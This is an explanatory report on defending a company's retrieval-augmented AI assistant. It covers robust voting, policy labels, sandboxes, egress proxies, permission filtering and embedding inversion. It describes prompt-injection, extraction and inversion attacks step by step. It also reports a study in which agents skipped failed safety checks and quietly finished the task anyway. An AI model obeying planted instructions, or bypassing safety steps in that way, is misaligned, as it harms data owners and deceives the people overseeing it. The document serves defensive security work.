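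The simplest way to combine the answers is a vote. Suppose the company's search returns ten passages about a supplier's payment terms, and an attacker has planted one of them. Of the nine genuine passages, five say 30 days and two, from an old contract, say 60 days. The other two don't mention payment terms, so the model answers "I don't know" for those, which doesn't count as a vote. The planted passage also says 60 days, so the correct answer, 30 days, wins five to three.

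In general, let $n_1$ be the number of votes for the leading answer among the remaining genuine passages, $n_2$ the number for the runner-up, and $k'$ the number of planted passages. The attacker can't change the result if

$$n_1-n_2>k'$$

Here the difference is 5 − 2 = 3, which is greater than 1. An attacker who knows exactly how the system works and can write anything in the planted passage still can't change the result, because one passage can add only one vote.

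Voting works when the model has to choose from a list of answers. For short written answers, where "30 days" and "payment is due in 30 days" should count as the same, RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer and keeps those that appear often enough. The model then writes a final answer from these keywords without seeing the passages. For longer text, another version combines the next-word predictions that the model makes from each passage.

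Xiang and colleagues tested these methods with ten retrieved passages, one of them planted by an attacker. They could prove that the answer would stay correct, whatever the attacker wrote, for 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of questions with short written answers.

The defended system often did better in practice than the researchers could prove. On Natural Questions, planted instructions succeeded 85% of the time against an ordinary system using the small Mistral 7B model. The keyword method reduced this to 11%, and the defended system answered 62% of questions correctly under attack, although the researchers could guarantee only 26%. The defense reduced accuracy only slightly on short questions when no one was attacking. Answers took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long.

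The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The attacker controls no more of the retrieved passages than the calculation allows for. In the experiments, the guarantee disappeared when five of the ten passages were planted.
- More genuine passages contain the right answer than planted passages contain a false one.
- Each passage, or small group of passages, is enough to answer the question on its own.

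The company can't always rely on the first two. If only the contract and one invoice state the payment terms, one planted passage would lose the vote two to one, but two would tie it. The 500-word email from the earlier example would supply five passages, enough to win, so the company would also need to limit how many passages come from the same source.

The third assumption rules out questions such as whether a supplier's new offer is better than last year's terms, because no single passage contains both. Xiang and colleagues suggest breaking such questions into simpler ones, but didn't test this.

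The proof also requires the genuine passages and the correct answer, so a company can use it to test the system in advance but not to certify answers to employees' live questions. It covers only what the system writes, so an agent that also sends email still needs controls on its actions.

### When the next step depends on the text

Designs that separate planning from reading work best when the agent can plan the task in advance. Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent when the agent has to see what it retrieves before it can choose the right steps. By their count, 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks are data-dependent, compared with 44% of its banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks.

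In a typical case, the user asks the agent to read a bill in a file and pay it. Once FIDES has opened the file, its policy blocks the payment because untrusted text has influenced the decision. Costa and colleagues count this as the system working as intended, but an employee who wanted to pay the bill would see it as a failure.

Such requests are also the easiest to attack. Ma and colleagues grouped the tasks in *AutoDojo* by how much the user specified. Attacks succeeded far more often when the user named no action and told the agent to do whatever the content said. A defence that checks the agent's actions against the user's request has little to check them against when the request is that vague.

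The company can recover some of these tasks by giving the assistant a short list of allowed actions. A quarantined model could read each email and choose between scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply and forwarding the message to a preassigned colleague. Planted text could prompt the wrong choice, but it couldn't add a fourth option. An employee who needs the assistant to handle an unusual request from a supplier would still have to read the email and give specific instructions.

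### Labels that spread

With policy checks switched on, the ordinary agent's completion rate on Slack tasks in the table fell from 93.3% to 20.0%. Once it read one untrusted message, everything it did afterwards was labelled untrusted, and the checks blocked most of its remaining actions. FIDES limits this problem by keeping untrusted text behind variable names, but an unnecessary step can still cause it. In one Slack task, GPT-4o requested a list of channels it didn't need, and that request alone made the rest of the conversation untrusted.

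A real company would find the labels harder to manage than AgentDojo's developers did. Suppliers' lawyers draft parts of its contracts, customers write its support tickets, and the assistant's own notes summarise both. If the company applied the rule strictly, most of the corpus would soon count as untrusted. Someone would then have to check documents and mark them as trusted. A lawyer who approves a contract can confirm its payment terms, but she may miss a hidden line that only a model would read.

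Costa and colleagues mention that a system could make labels less strict by identifying the passages that influenced an answer and generating the answer again from those alone. A summary that drew only on the signed contract could then remain trusted even if the search had also returned an email.

### Policies and approval requests

Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. The CaMeL paper lists this among the system's limitations, and Willison doubts that ordinary users can do it, since he finds such rules difficult himself after two decades in application security. Good defaults would help a company that uses standard tools for mail and documents, but only its staff could supply the rules for its own purchasing system.

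When a policy doesn't settle whether an action is allowed, CaMeL asks the user. Willison predicted in 2023 that users who got too many of these requests would learn to click "OK" without reading them, and CaMeL's developers share the concern. An employee who sees 20 requests a day will see about 5,000 in a working year, and perhaps one of them will be an attack. Neither Willison nor CaMeL's developers measured how often users would miss it. Tracking where each value came from should at least make the requests more informative. For example, a request could include "This address came from an outside email and isn't in the supplier directory" instead of just "Send this email?"

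The company also has to put the policy checks in the right place. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026, a different team from *AutoDojo*'s) studied agents whose instructions included safety steps, such as scanning a report before uploading it. When the researchers made the safety step fail, the agents sometimes skipped the step and found another way to finish the job. This happened in 41 of 249 runs, compared with 9 of 247 when the researchers introduced failures at random. In 39 of those 50 cases the agent completed the task, so a user who looked only at the result would have noticed nothing wrong.

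In a further experiment, the team added software that checked the safety requirements immediately before each sensitive action, however the agent had reached it. Without this enforcement, the agents broke the requirements 97 times. The team scheduled 576 runs with it and saw no violations.

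## What do sandboxes around code, network and tools add?

The designs in the previous section limit what an agent may do with its tools, but the company assistant also depends on ordinary software. The assistant opens attachments from strangers, runs code written by a model, and holds credentials for the company's mail and files. A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, networks, credentials and system functions a program can reach. It can limit the harmful effect, the fourth condition for a successful attack (*H* in the earlier formula), whether or not the model has followed a planted instruction.

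### Containers, gVisor, microVMs and WebAssembly

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much they share with the host, the computer on which they run. The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls files, memory and network connections. Programs request access to these through system calls. If the kernel code that handles a system call has a bug, a malicious program can sometimes exploit it to take over the whole computer.

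An ordinary container, such as a Docker container, gives a program its own view of files and other processes, but the program still makes its system calls to the host's kernel. Developers can block the calls it doesn't need, but this is difficult because blocking more calls makes the container safer and also breaks more software. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) reports that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different calls, while a typical Ubuntu installation from 2015 needs 224.

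gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel is itself an ordinary program, which reimplements Linux's system calls and makes only a restricted set of its own calls to the host. According to the gVisor developers, an attacker would have to exploit both kernels to break out, and the two share no code. Software that needs a feature missing from gVisor's kernel won't run properly.

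A virtual machine gives the program its own complete kernel, and the processor's virtualisation hardware separates that kernel from the host's. Ordinary virtual machines typically take seconds to start, but a microVM starts much faster because it leaves out most of a normal computer's devices. Firecracker, which Amazon Web Services built to run its customers' code, has about 50,000 lines of code, 96% fewer than the widely used alternative QEMU. An attacker would need a bug in Firecracker or in the host's virtualisation software to escape the microVM. If the bug is in Firecracker, an extra wrapper still limits the attacker to 24 system calls.

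WebAssembly is a compact code format that isolates a single program, which runs inside another program called the runtime. The isolated program has its own block of memory and can't open a file or a connection unless the runtime supplies a function for doing so. An attacker who finds a bug in the runtime gains control of the process around it, with whatever access that process has. Agache and colleagues considered a related method, which isolates code inside the runtime of a language such as Java or JavaScript. They rejected it because Amazon's customers bring programs of every kind. They also note that running several customers' code in one process makes it harder to resist side-channel attacks, in which a program infers secrets from clues such as timing.

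For start-up times, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, give the approximate figures in this table.

| Sandbox | What it shares with the host | What a break-out requires | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Docker container | The kernel, apart from any calls that developers block | A bug in the host's kernel | 300 ms |
| gVisor | A restricted set of kernel calls | Bugs in gVisor's kernel and the host's | 200 ms |
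| Firecracker microVM | The processor and the virtualisation software | A bug in Firecracker or the virtualisation software | 100 ms |
| WebAssembly | The process that contains the runtime | A bug in the runtime | No kernel to boot |

The container is probably the slowest to start because of Docker's own setup. gVisor's *Performance Guide* attributes most of the start-up delay in its tests to Docker. Wang and Zheng's own product, Sandlock, starts in about 6 milliseconds, but it relies on the host's kernel to enforce its rules, and they don't claim it protects against kernel bugs.

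These differences matter most to agents that run many short commands. A programming agent that runs 40 commands a minute, each in a new container, would wait 12 seconds of every minute for containers to start, compared with a quarter of a second with Sandlock. The company assistant might start one sandbox per question, so its users would hardly notice the delay.

Sandboxes can also slow programs down while they run. In a benchmark from gVisor (2021), a simple system call took 62 nanoseconds on ordinary Linux and 830 under gVisor with hardware virtualisation. Programs that mostly calculate slow down very little, because gVisor doesn't interfere with their instructions. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes healthcare agents running under gVisor, reports that it added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each network connection and 20% to 40% to the time for reading files in sequence. The model took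 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond.

In 2020 tests by Agache and colleagues, Firecracker added only about 3 MB of memory per microVM, compared with 131 MB for QEMU. But it handled small random disk reads at only 52 MB a second, on hardware capable of 1 GB a second. The developers expected to fix this problem.

A microVM isn't automatically the safest choice. gVisor's *Security Model* argues that virtualisation hardware doesn't by itself make a system more or less secure, because security depends on how much of the host the surrounding software exposes. The gVisor developers have an interest in that argument, but Agache and colleagues also recommend a long list of host settings and say that no single layer stops every side-channel attack.

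### Boundaries along the retrieval pipeline

Separate boundaries around each stage of the assistant limit what one compromise exposes. If a company put the whole assistant in one microVM, an attacker who took over the attachment reader, the index, the mail credentials or the model's code could reach the others.

The indexing program has to open every PDF and spreadsheet that arrives by email. Software for reading these formats is complicated, and a malformed file can exploit a bug in it. If the same program holds the passwords to every mailbox, an attacker can steal them without fooling a language model. The company can instead pass each attachment to a disposable worker, a new sandbox that contains only that file and has no network connection or credentials. The system destroys the worker after it returns the file's contents as plain text. Starting a microVM for each of 2,000 daily attachments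 would add about 200 seconds of processing a day. The returned text may still include a hidden instruction, because the worker extracts whatever text the file contains.

The next step, the search, can run in a separate retrieval service with credentials that let it read the index but not change it, while only the indexing program can write. The agent sends the service a question and the employee's identity, and receives five chunks. An attacker who takes control of the agent can't use this route to plant more documents or delete the evidence of an earlier one, though they can still request anything the employee may read.

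Putting the index in a stronger sandbox may not help much. According to gVisor's guide, sandboxing a trusted database may provide minimal benefit, because the users' data is already inside the sandbox and an attacker doesn't need to break out to reach it.

Code that the model writes needs its own sandbox with no connection to the index. If an employee asks for the total of a supplier's invoices, the surrounding program can copy only those invoices into the sandbox, so the code has no access to other documents such as contracts.

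*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) applies the same idea to programming agents. Each job runs in a Firecracker microVM with a copy of the project, without the files that usually contain passwords or keys. The agent's changes come back as a list of edits, and a program outside the microVM decides on every file before it writes any of them. This prevents an agent from putting a rewritten version of a sensitive configuration file into use unnoticed.

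### Credentials for one task

Many agents hold a long-lived key that opens everything they might need. It is safer to issue a new credential for each task. When the employee asks about payment terms, an ordinary program could give the retrieval service a token to read the supplier folder for ten minutes. If an attacker later found the token in a log, it would have expired, and even before then it could not have opened the payroll folder. Someone has to decide which folders each kind of task needs. If staff get tired of failed requests and make every token cover the whole drive, only the time limit still helps.

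In Ghosh's system, the real key never enters the sandbox. The code inside gets a placeholder, and when it contacts the key's service, a proxy on the host machine replaces the placeholder with the key. The proxy does this in only one part of the request and only for approved hosts. If the placeholder appears elsewhere in traffic that the proxy can read, the proxy blocks it.

An attacker who controls the sandbox can't steal the key, but can use the service through the proxy until the job ends. If the key allows the agent to delete files, the attacker can delete them too. The key's permissions therefore matter as much as where the company stores it.

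### Controlling what leaves

Egress control limits which outside addresses a system may contact and what it may send. The strictest rule allows no connections, which suits the attachment reader. A program that needs some connections can send them through a proxy, which checks each destination against an allow-list.

Ghosh's system shows how much such a check has to cover:

1. The microVM has no network card, so programs inside it can reach the network only through the proxy on the host.
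2. The proxy translates the site's name into a numeric address. The microVM makes no such lookups itself, because a lookup is also an outgoing message.
3. The proxy refuses addresses inside the company's network, even if their names are on the allow-list. This prevents an attacker from using the agent to reach internal services.
4. It connects to the exact address that it checked, so the site's owner can't substitute another one in between. For encrypted connections, it also checks that the site named in the opening message matches the request.
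5. If a site is not on the list, the connection waits up to two minutes for a person outside the sandbox to approve it.

The system passed all 13 of its end-to-end checks, and automated tests with malformed input found nine faults, which Ghosh has fixed. These are one developer's tests of an early version, which doesn't yet use Firecracker's extra wrapper.

Even a proxy that works perfectly can let data out through an allowed destination, because it approves where data goes but doesn't control what is sent. Allowing a file-sharing site for the company's account may also allow access to an attacker's account on the same site. Some services also pass requests on to others. Ghosh gives the example of a public service that fetches packages for the programming language Go and could relay data from the agent's workspace.

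Wang and Zheng therefore call address allow-lists necessary but not sufficient. Sandlock can also restrict the type of web request and which part of a site it reaches. For example, a rule might let the agent read from one folder of a file-sharing site but not upload anything. The proxy has to decrypt encrypted traffic to enforce such a rule, which works only if programs in the sandbox accept the proxy's certificate. Even then, data can leak out in the address of a read-only request.

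Some requests never pass through the agent's proxy. In the EchoLeak attack, the employee's browser fetched the image that carried the data. The chat window has to block remote images to close that route. The software can also check links, for example by opening only addresses that appeared in full in a source before the model read any private data. ZombieAgent got around a similar rule with complete addresses prepared in advance, so a cautious design also limits which sites can supply links. Using cached copies of web pages, as ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode does, avoids live requests.

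Products for programming agents now combine several of these controls. Ghosh describes Anthropic's sandbox-runtime as using the operating system's sandboxing features to restrict an agent on the user's computer and sending the agent's network traffic through a proxy that filters by domain. Docker Sandboxes uses microVMs. *SideKernel* (2026) compared five microVM products. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel each passed 19 of 23 capability tests, and the other three each passed 12. The tests measured how usable the products are, so a high score doesn't show that a sandbox is hard to escape.

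Incidents in 2026 showed that misconfigured or incomplete sandboxes can fail in practice.

### IsolateGPT's separate applications

A sandbox around the whole assistant doesn't separate the tools inside it. In many agents, descriptions and results from the mail tool, the file store and every other application go into the same model's input. Text that arrives through one application can therefore control another.

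*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) gives each application its own process, language model instance and memory. A central program called the hub receives the user's request and chooses the application to handle it. If that application needs help from another, it has to send a message in a fixed format through the hub, and the user has to consent. Ordinary code passes the messages, so planted text can't override the rules for passing them. The hub also compares each request with the plan it made before any application ran, and warns the user if it is unexpected.

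In one test, a user worked with Gmail and Google Drive, and a malicious email contained instructions for the model to steal a confidential document from Drive. In a system without isolation, the model sent the document to the attacker and then deleted both emails. In IsolateGPT, the mail application couldn't reach Drive without the user's permission, and the attack failed.

The separation also prevented accidental disclosures. A user gave a medical application details of recent heart surgery and later booked a flight. In the ordinary system, the model included the surgery in the booking because the travel application had requested personal information. IsolateGPT required the user's permission before sharing anything, and when the user refused, the travel application had to request the missing details.

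Wu and colleagues then ran 1,598 attacks from an extended version of a standard collection. On average, 20.2% succeeded against the ordinary system. In IsolateGPT, 7.6% led to a permission request, always with a warning, and would succeed only if the user approved the request. The researchers didn't test how often real users would do so.

IsolateGPT gave correct final answers as often as the ordinary system in the tests that used applications. It was slower, particularly when a task needed several applications. The table shows average times with GPT-4.

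| Type of request | Ordinary system | IsolateGPT | Increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No application | 19.5 s | 21.4 s | 10% |
| One application | 32.0 s | 39.2 s | 22% |
| Several applications working separately | 30.3 s | 65.3 s | 116% |
| Several applications exchanging data | 24.7 s | 49.3 s | 99% |

For about three-quarters of requests, the delay was under 30%. Most of the extra time went on planning and retrieving information from memory, because the hub and each application do both. Wu and colleagues started every application afresh for each request, which made IsolateGPT slower than it would be in regular use. But their software granted every permission automatically, so the figures exclude the time a person would spend reading permission requests. In a sample of the tests, IsolateGPT also cost 1.85 times as much to run.

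Attacks that stay inside one application are outside IsolateGPT's scope. If a mail application can search old messages and send new ones, an attacker can use a planted email to try to make it forward confidential messages without contacting another application. IsolateGPT still asks the user before it sends an email, so the last defence is again the user reading the request.

### An email that the assistant is allowed to send

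Suppose the company builds all of these boundaries without a flaw. The supplier's email arrives with its hidden line, and a disposable worker extracts the text safely. When an employee asks about payment terms, the retrieval service uses its read-only credentials to return the email among the five chunks. The model follows the hidden line and requests the confidential price list, which the employee is allowed to read. It then attaches the list to an email. The task's credential allows the assistant to send mail, and the company's mail server is on the allow-list, so the message goes out.

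The assistant read a document and sent an email, both of which it was authorised to do. No program escaped from a sandbox or used a stolen key. A stronger microVM would have made no difference because, as the gVisor developers warn, an attacker who controls a program keeps whatever access its sandbox permits.

To stop the email, the company has to control the action itself. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* that a system should separate planning from action enough to check, delay or block an unsafe decision before it takes effect. CaMeL and FIDES do this in code with source labels and policy checks, and an employee's approval can serve the same purpose.

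Sandboxes still remove other ways to cause the same harm. Suppose the planted text tells the model to send the figures out through an image, through code with network access and by email, and each attempt has an independent 20% chance of working once the model obeys. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, close to the invented figure of 0.5 in the first section. Blocking remote images and disconnecting the code from the network would leave only the email, at 20%. With the other three factors unchanged, the chance that a malicious message succeeds would fall from about 2.2% to 0.9%. An attacker who knew about the change could concentrate on email and might raise its chance of working above 20%.

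The company therefore needs to know which harms each technique would leave for another control to handle.

| Technique | Harm it stops | Harm it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Disposable attachment reader | A malformed file takes over the indexing program | Hidden instructions survive in the extracted text |
| Container, gVisor or microVM | Malicious code reaches the host, unless it can exploit a bug in the boundary | The code misuses whatever is inside the sandbox |
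| WebAssembly | A module opens files or connections without permission | The module misuses the functions that the runtime supplies |
| Read-only retrieval service | A compromised agent changes or deletes the index | The agent reads anything the employee may read |
| Code execution without the index | The model's code searches the company's documents | The code alters or leaks the data it received |
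| Task-specific credentials | An attacker uses a stolen key later or in other folders | The agent misuses its access during the task |
| Allow-list and proxy | The agent contacts unapproved or internal addresses | Data leaves through an approved service |
| Blocked images and checked links | Data leaves in an image address or an altered link | The choice among complete links reveals information |
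| Cached web pages | A site's owner observes the agent's requests | Planted or outdated text affects the answer |
| Separate applications, as in IsolateGPT | One application takes another's data without consent | An attack stays inside one application, or the user approves it |

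## Can the document store be kept confidential?

A document store can leak even when nobody has planted malicious instructions in it. An employee may ask an ordinary question and get an answer drawn from a contract she shouldn't see, or a thief may copy the index and work out what the documents contained. Injection classifiers and model training don't prevent these leaks, because neither involves a planted instruction.

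### Files that were open but hard to find

In many companies, more people can open a file than should. In the Microsoft blog post *Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents*, Minasyan (2025) attributes most of this to settings rather than malice. Someone leaves a site open to the whole organisation, the default sharing link gives everyone access, or a folder's permissions stop matching those of the site that contains it.

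As with the payroll folder, an assistant makes such files much easier to find. Suppose a manager saves a plan to close a warehouse on a site that all staff can open. A warehouse worker who has never heard of the site asks whether any changes are coming, and the search returns the plan. The assistant applied every permission correctly, so a better permission check in the search would not help, and the company has to correct the permissions themselves.

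Restricted SharePoint Search, which Microsoft is now retiring, gave customers time to do this work. Microsoft also sells tools for it. One reports how many people can open each site, another replaces a site's permissions with a short list of approved users, and a third checks the customer's 100 most active sites every week. A forgotten site is unlikely to be among those 100, so administrators also need to check less active sites themselves.

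### Whose permissions the search uses

An assistant can also return documents that the employee has no permission to open. The indexing program has to read every document, so the company gives it a service account, which belongs to software instead of a person. If the search uses the same account, it can return anything in the store to anyone who asks. Okta, which sells identity software, lists this as a common mistake in *How to Secure RAG Workflows*.

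Telling the model not to reveal documents that the employee can't open is not a dependable safeguard, because the model can't reliably identify those documents and a persistent employee may persuade it to reveal them anyway. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, assume that a model may leak anything it receives, so they put the permission check before the program builds the prompt.

The search needs the identity of the employee making the request. In a token exchange, the agent trades the employee's login token for a new one that identifies both the employee and the agent. The search then returns only documents that both of them may read. If the agent may read the contracts but the employee may not, the contracts stay out of the results. The agent's other tools need the same check, because a reporting tool that uses its own account with broad access could expose documents the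 employee may not read.

### The same question from two employees

Suppose a buyer and a warehouse supervisor both ask the assistant what the company pays for steel brackets. The table shows the nine chunks that best match the question. The buyer is allowed to read all of them.

| Rank | Chunk | Similarity | Supervisor may read it |
|---:|---|---:|---|
| 1 | Supplier's price list | 0.95 | No |
| 2 | Contract schedule | 0.92 | No |
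| 3 | Finance memo | 0.90 | No |
| 4 | Delivery note | 0.84 | Yes |
| 5 | Negotiation notes | 0.82 | No |
| 6 | Supplier's public catalogue | 0.79 | Yes |
| 7 | Stock record | 0.75 | Yes |
| 8 | Parts manual | 0.70 | Yes |
| 9 | Packing guide | 0.66 | Yes |

With no permission check, both employees' questions retrieve the first five chunks, because the similarity formula doesn't depend on who is asking. Arceo and Narsing tested this in an index shared by several customers, and between 98% and 100% of their test queries returned another customer's data.

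A program can check permissions after the ranking or before it. If $D$ is the store, $q$ the question and $u$ the user, checking afterwards gives

$$\{d\in \text{Top}_k(q;\,D) : u \text{ may read } d\}$$

and checking beforehand gives

$$\text{Top}_k(q;\,\{d\in D : u \text{ may read } d\})$$

If the program checks permissions after the search, it finds the top five chunks and discards four, leaving the supervisor with only the delivery note. If it checks them before, the search ranks only what the supervisor may read and returns five chunks, including the public catalogue with its list price.

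Checking permissions after retrieval works less well as more of the store becomes off limits. If the supervisor could read a random 10% of the matching chunks, all five results would be forbidden 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and the assistant would have no retrieved text to use. The program could fetch 50 chunks and keep the permitted ones, but then more confidential text would leave the store with each question.

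*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls filtering after the search the easiest option to build but insufficient alone, because the store has already released the forbidden chunk and a single faulty filter would pass it to the model. Arceo and Narsing worry less about its security than about missing results. Both sources prefer filtering during the search.

Filtering during the search can also make it miss permitted matches. Many fast indexes link each embedding to its near neighbours and find matches by following these links. If the filter rules out most of the neighbours, the search can get stuck before it reaches a permitted match. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) describes designs that add links so that a path to permitted matches remains.

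The permissions also have to be stored with each chunk. If a folder holds 3,000 chunks, changing its access list may mean updating 3,000 records, and any that the program misses will keep the old permissions.

### Separate indexes or a shared one

A firm that runs assistants for many customers could give each customer a separate index. A search of one index can't return a chunk from another, even if somebody forgets a filter. The software still has to send each question to the right index, but that's easier to test than a permission check on every chunk.

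Separation takes more storage and maintenance when people share documents. *Don't Stir the Pot!* points out that if each role has its own index, a document that *m* roles may read has to be stored *m* times. A staff handbook of 2,000 chunks, open to 30 roles, would be stored as 60,000 chunks and would have to be deleted from all 30 indexes. Different customers share few documents, so separation suits them better than it suits departments of one company.

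Within the company, a mixture of access controls makes more sense. The example insurer in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* filters most documents during the search, checks the results again, and keeps its most restricted class of documents in a separate index.

A shared index is safest when the database itself enforces the access rule, so a programmer can't leave the filter out of a query. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) reports a test in which this change reduced leaks between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. The difference is about two queries, and zero leaks in 1,000 is still consistent with a true rate of 0.3%. The stronger argument is that the database applies the same rule to every row it reads.

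In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) benchmarked a single PostgreSQL database holding the text, permissions and embeddings for 50,000 documents. Searches limited to one customer took 74% less time than in the usual arrangement, which keeps embeddings in a specialised database and permissions in another. Using one database also removed the delay in copying changes between two.

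### What survives a deletion

When the legal department withdraws a contract, the assistant may keep quoting it until the index is updated. In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this early on with Microsoft 365 Copilot. They put documents on SharePoint, deleted them, and repeated the same question until Copilot's answer changed.

In tests with confidential documents, Copilot kept using the text for an average of 164 seconds after researchers deleted the whole document. When they removed only the sensitive passage, the delay was 183 seconds. In a test where an insider planted and then deleted a false sales report, Copilot still gave the false figures for 42 seconds, with a link to the deleted file.

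RoyChowdhury and colleagues argue that a brief sharing mistake could leak a document in the same way. Suppose a manager shares the warehouse plan with everyone, then withdraws the link a minute later. The mistake would once have been harmless if nobody had opened the file. But the indexing program may have copied the plan during that minute, along with the permission to show it. The researchers measured the delay after deletions, not after permission changes, and their figures describe Copilot in 2024. Other delays can be far longer. For example, Restricted Content Discovery can take a week or more on the largest SharePoint sites.

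A company can shorten the delay by updating the index whenever a file changes, which takes more computing power, or by checking the current permissions on each retrieved chunk before the model sees it. For the company here, the second option adds five quick checks to each question. It would also catch deleted files, since there would be no file to open.

A system can keep an answer for much longer than three minutes after the source document is removed. The privacy survey *SoK* warns that systems keep generated answers in logs, conversation histories and caches, from which later queries may retrieve them. Suppose the assistant saves time by reusing an old answer when a new question is nearly identical. The buyer asks about bracket prices at 9:00, and the supervisor asks at 9:05. The assistant shows the supervisor the buyer's cached answer without running a search, so it never checks the supervisor's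 permissions.

People also copy answers into new files. *ConfusedPilot* describes a case in which an employee saves Copilot's answer in a report, Copilot indexes the report, and someone then deletes the original document. The content remains in the report, which has a different owner and different permissions.

Labels like those in FIDES, the information-flow system described earlier, are one way to handle this. If the program stores the sources with each answer, it can show the answer only to people who may read every source, and delete the answer when a source disappears. This makes the cache less useful, because employees with different permissions can seldom share an answer. It also doesn't protect a paragraph that somebody has pasted into a slide.

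A long conversation has a similar problem, because chunks retrieved earlier stay in the model's input. If the buyer moves to another department halfway through, the assistant can still answer from the price list. Arceo and Narsing would have the system check permissions again at every turn.

### Turning embeddings back into text

An embedding model puts similar texts close together, so someone with an embedding can search for the text that produced it. Some companies treat embeddings as safe to share because they look like meaningless lists of numbers. These companies may send only the embeddings to a hosted vector database and keep the text themselves.

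Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, built an attack called Vec2Text that does this in a loop:

1. A trained model makes a first guess at the text from the embedding.
2. The program embeds the guess with the same embedding model that the victim used.
3. A second model compares the two embeddings and writes a corrected guess.
4. The program repeats the process for up to 50 rounds, or stops when the guess no longer gets closer.

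An attacker whose guess produces exactly the stolen embedding has almost certainly found the original text. Pursuing several candidate texts at once raised the exact recovery rate for short Wikipedia passages from 40.6% to 92.0%.

The table gives the best results for each kind of text. The word score, out of 100, combines the share of the original tokens that the attack recovered with the share of recovered tokens that were right.

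| Embedding model | Text | Average length in tokens | Recovered exactly | Word score |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GTR-base | Wikipedia | 32 | 92.0% | 99 |
| OpenAI ada-002 | Web passages | 32 | 60.9% | 96 |
| OpenAI ada-002 | Web passages | 81 | 8.0% | 84 |
| GTR-base | Clinical notes | 32 | 26.0% | 81 |

Longer texts are harder to recover because an embedding has the same number of values however much text it represents. The company's 100-word chunks would be roughly 130 tokens each. On five unfamiliar collections with texts of about that length, the word scores ranged from 52 to 65.

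An imperfect copy can still reveal confidential information. The attack recovered 89% of patients' full names from the clinical notes, even though it reproduced only about a quarter of the notes exactly. The names were invented replacements for the real ones. A garbled contract clause would still harm the company if the supplier and price were correct.

Newer embedding models are vulnerable too. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) used the same method on texts of 60 to 80 characters, about the length of a short question. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 47.4% of health-related requests and 24.5% of general ones, ignoring capitalization. The rates for Mistral's model were 31.6% and 18.5%. They ran at most five rounds and followed only one candidate, so an attacker who ran more rounds or followed more candidates might do better. Training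 the attack for the OpenAI model took about 62 hours on five graphics processors, which many criminals could afford to rent.

Vec2Text requires the stolen embeddings and query access to the embedding model that produced them. Anyone can buy that access for a popular commercial model. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes a later method, Zero2Text, that needs the same access but no training in advance, because a language model proposes sentences and the program learns from the results as it runs.

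Keeping the choice of embedding model secret helps less than it seems. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced vec2vec, which translates embeddings from an unknown model into those of a known one without needing any text paired with its embedding. This works because different models arrange texts in similar patterns. The program learns a translation that preserves the distances between texts and returns each embedding to its starting point when reversed.

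The attacker does need a lot of embeddings. In one test, 50,000 from the unknown model worked almost as well as a million, while 10,000 gave very poor translations. The company's 200,000 chunks would be plenty. After translation, a standard inversion method revealed some information about up to 80% of a sample of 50 emails, though only for the best pairs of models. GPT-4o judged whether each reconstruction revealed anything, and many were vague. In one, an expense report that was ready for approval became an "upcoming expense statement".

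Most thieves won't need to invert embeddings, because many stores keep each chunk's text beside its embedding, and a thief who copies both can read the text. *SoK* found no work on protecting that text among its 72 papers. Inversion matters mainly when a company has deleted or withheld the text and believes the remaining embeddings are harmless.

### Copying the store one question at a time

Someone without access to the database can try to copy its contents through the assistant. Zeng and colleagues' early tests, described above, showed that a model will often repeat retrieved passages when asked. Later attackers automated the questioning so that each new question would reach a part of the store they hadn't seen. *Pirates of the RAG* (2024) used an open language model and an embedding model to steer the questions away from material it had already collected.

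*SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, 2026) replaced the language model with a simpler program that changes a query's tokens until the query is far enough from earlier ones. This attack needed up to 6.77 times fewer queries than existing attacks to extract half of a store. Against systems with active defences, it was the most effective attack on four of five targets and extracted between 50.7% and 96.3% of the contents.

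Permission checks limit such an attacker to documents they are already allowed to read, but copying those in bulk can still do damage. Suppose the purchasing manager who was about to leave for a competitor is allowed to read 40,000 chunks, and each question returns five. She would need at least 8,000 questions to see them all. With a limit of 200 questions a day, that would take at least 40 days, which would give a monitoring program time to detect the copying.

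The limit does little to protect particular secrets. If the prices she wants are in 50 chunks, she needs as few as ten questions. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes another defence, in which the assistant summarises passages instead of quoting them. This would help a publisher whose subscribers may read its books but not copy them, but it wouldn't protect the company's prices, because a summary of a price list still contains them.

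Some attackers want only to learn whether a certain document is in the store, an attack researchers call membership inference. A journalist might use it to check whether a leaked letter is genuine. If a hospital's assistant searches only the records of patients with one disease, finding a person's record there reveals that the person has the disease.

The first versions of this attack were crude. *Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?* (2024) pasted the suspected text into a question and asked whether it appeared in the model's context. If the document was in the store, the pasted text made the search return it. The model then answered yes or no. A filter can easily recognise a question like that.

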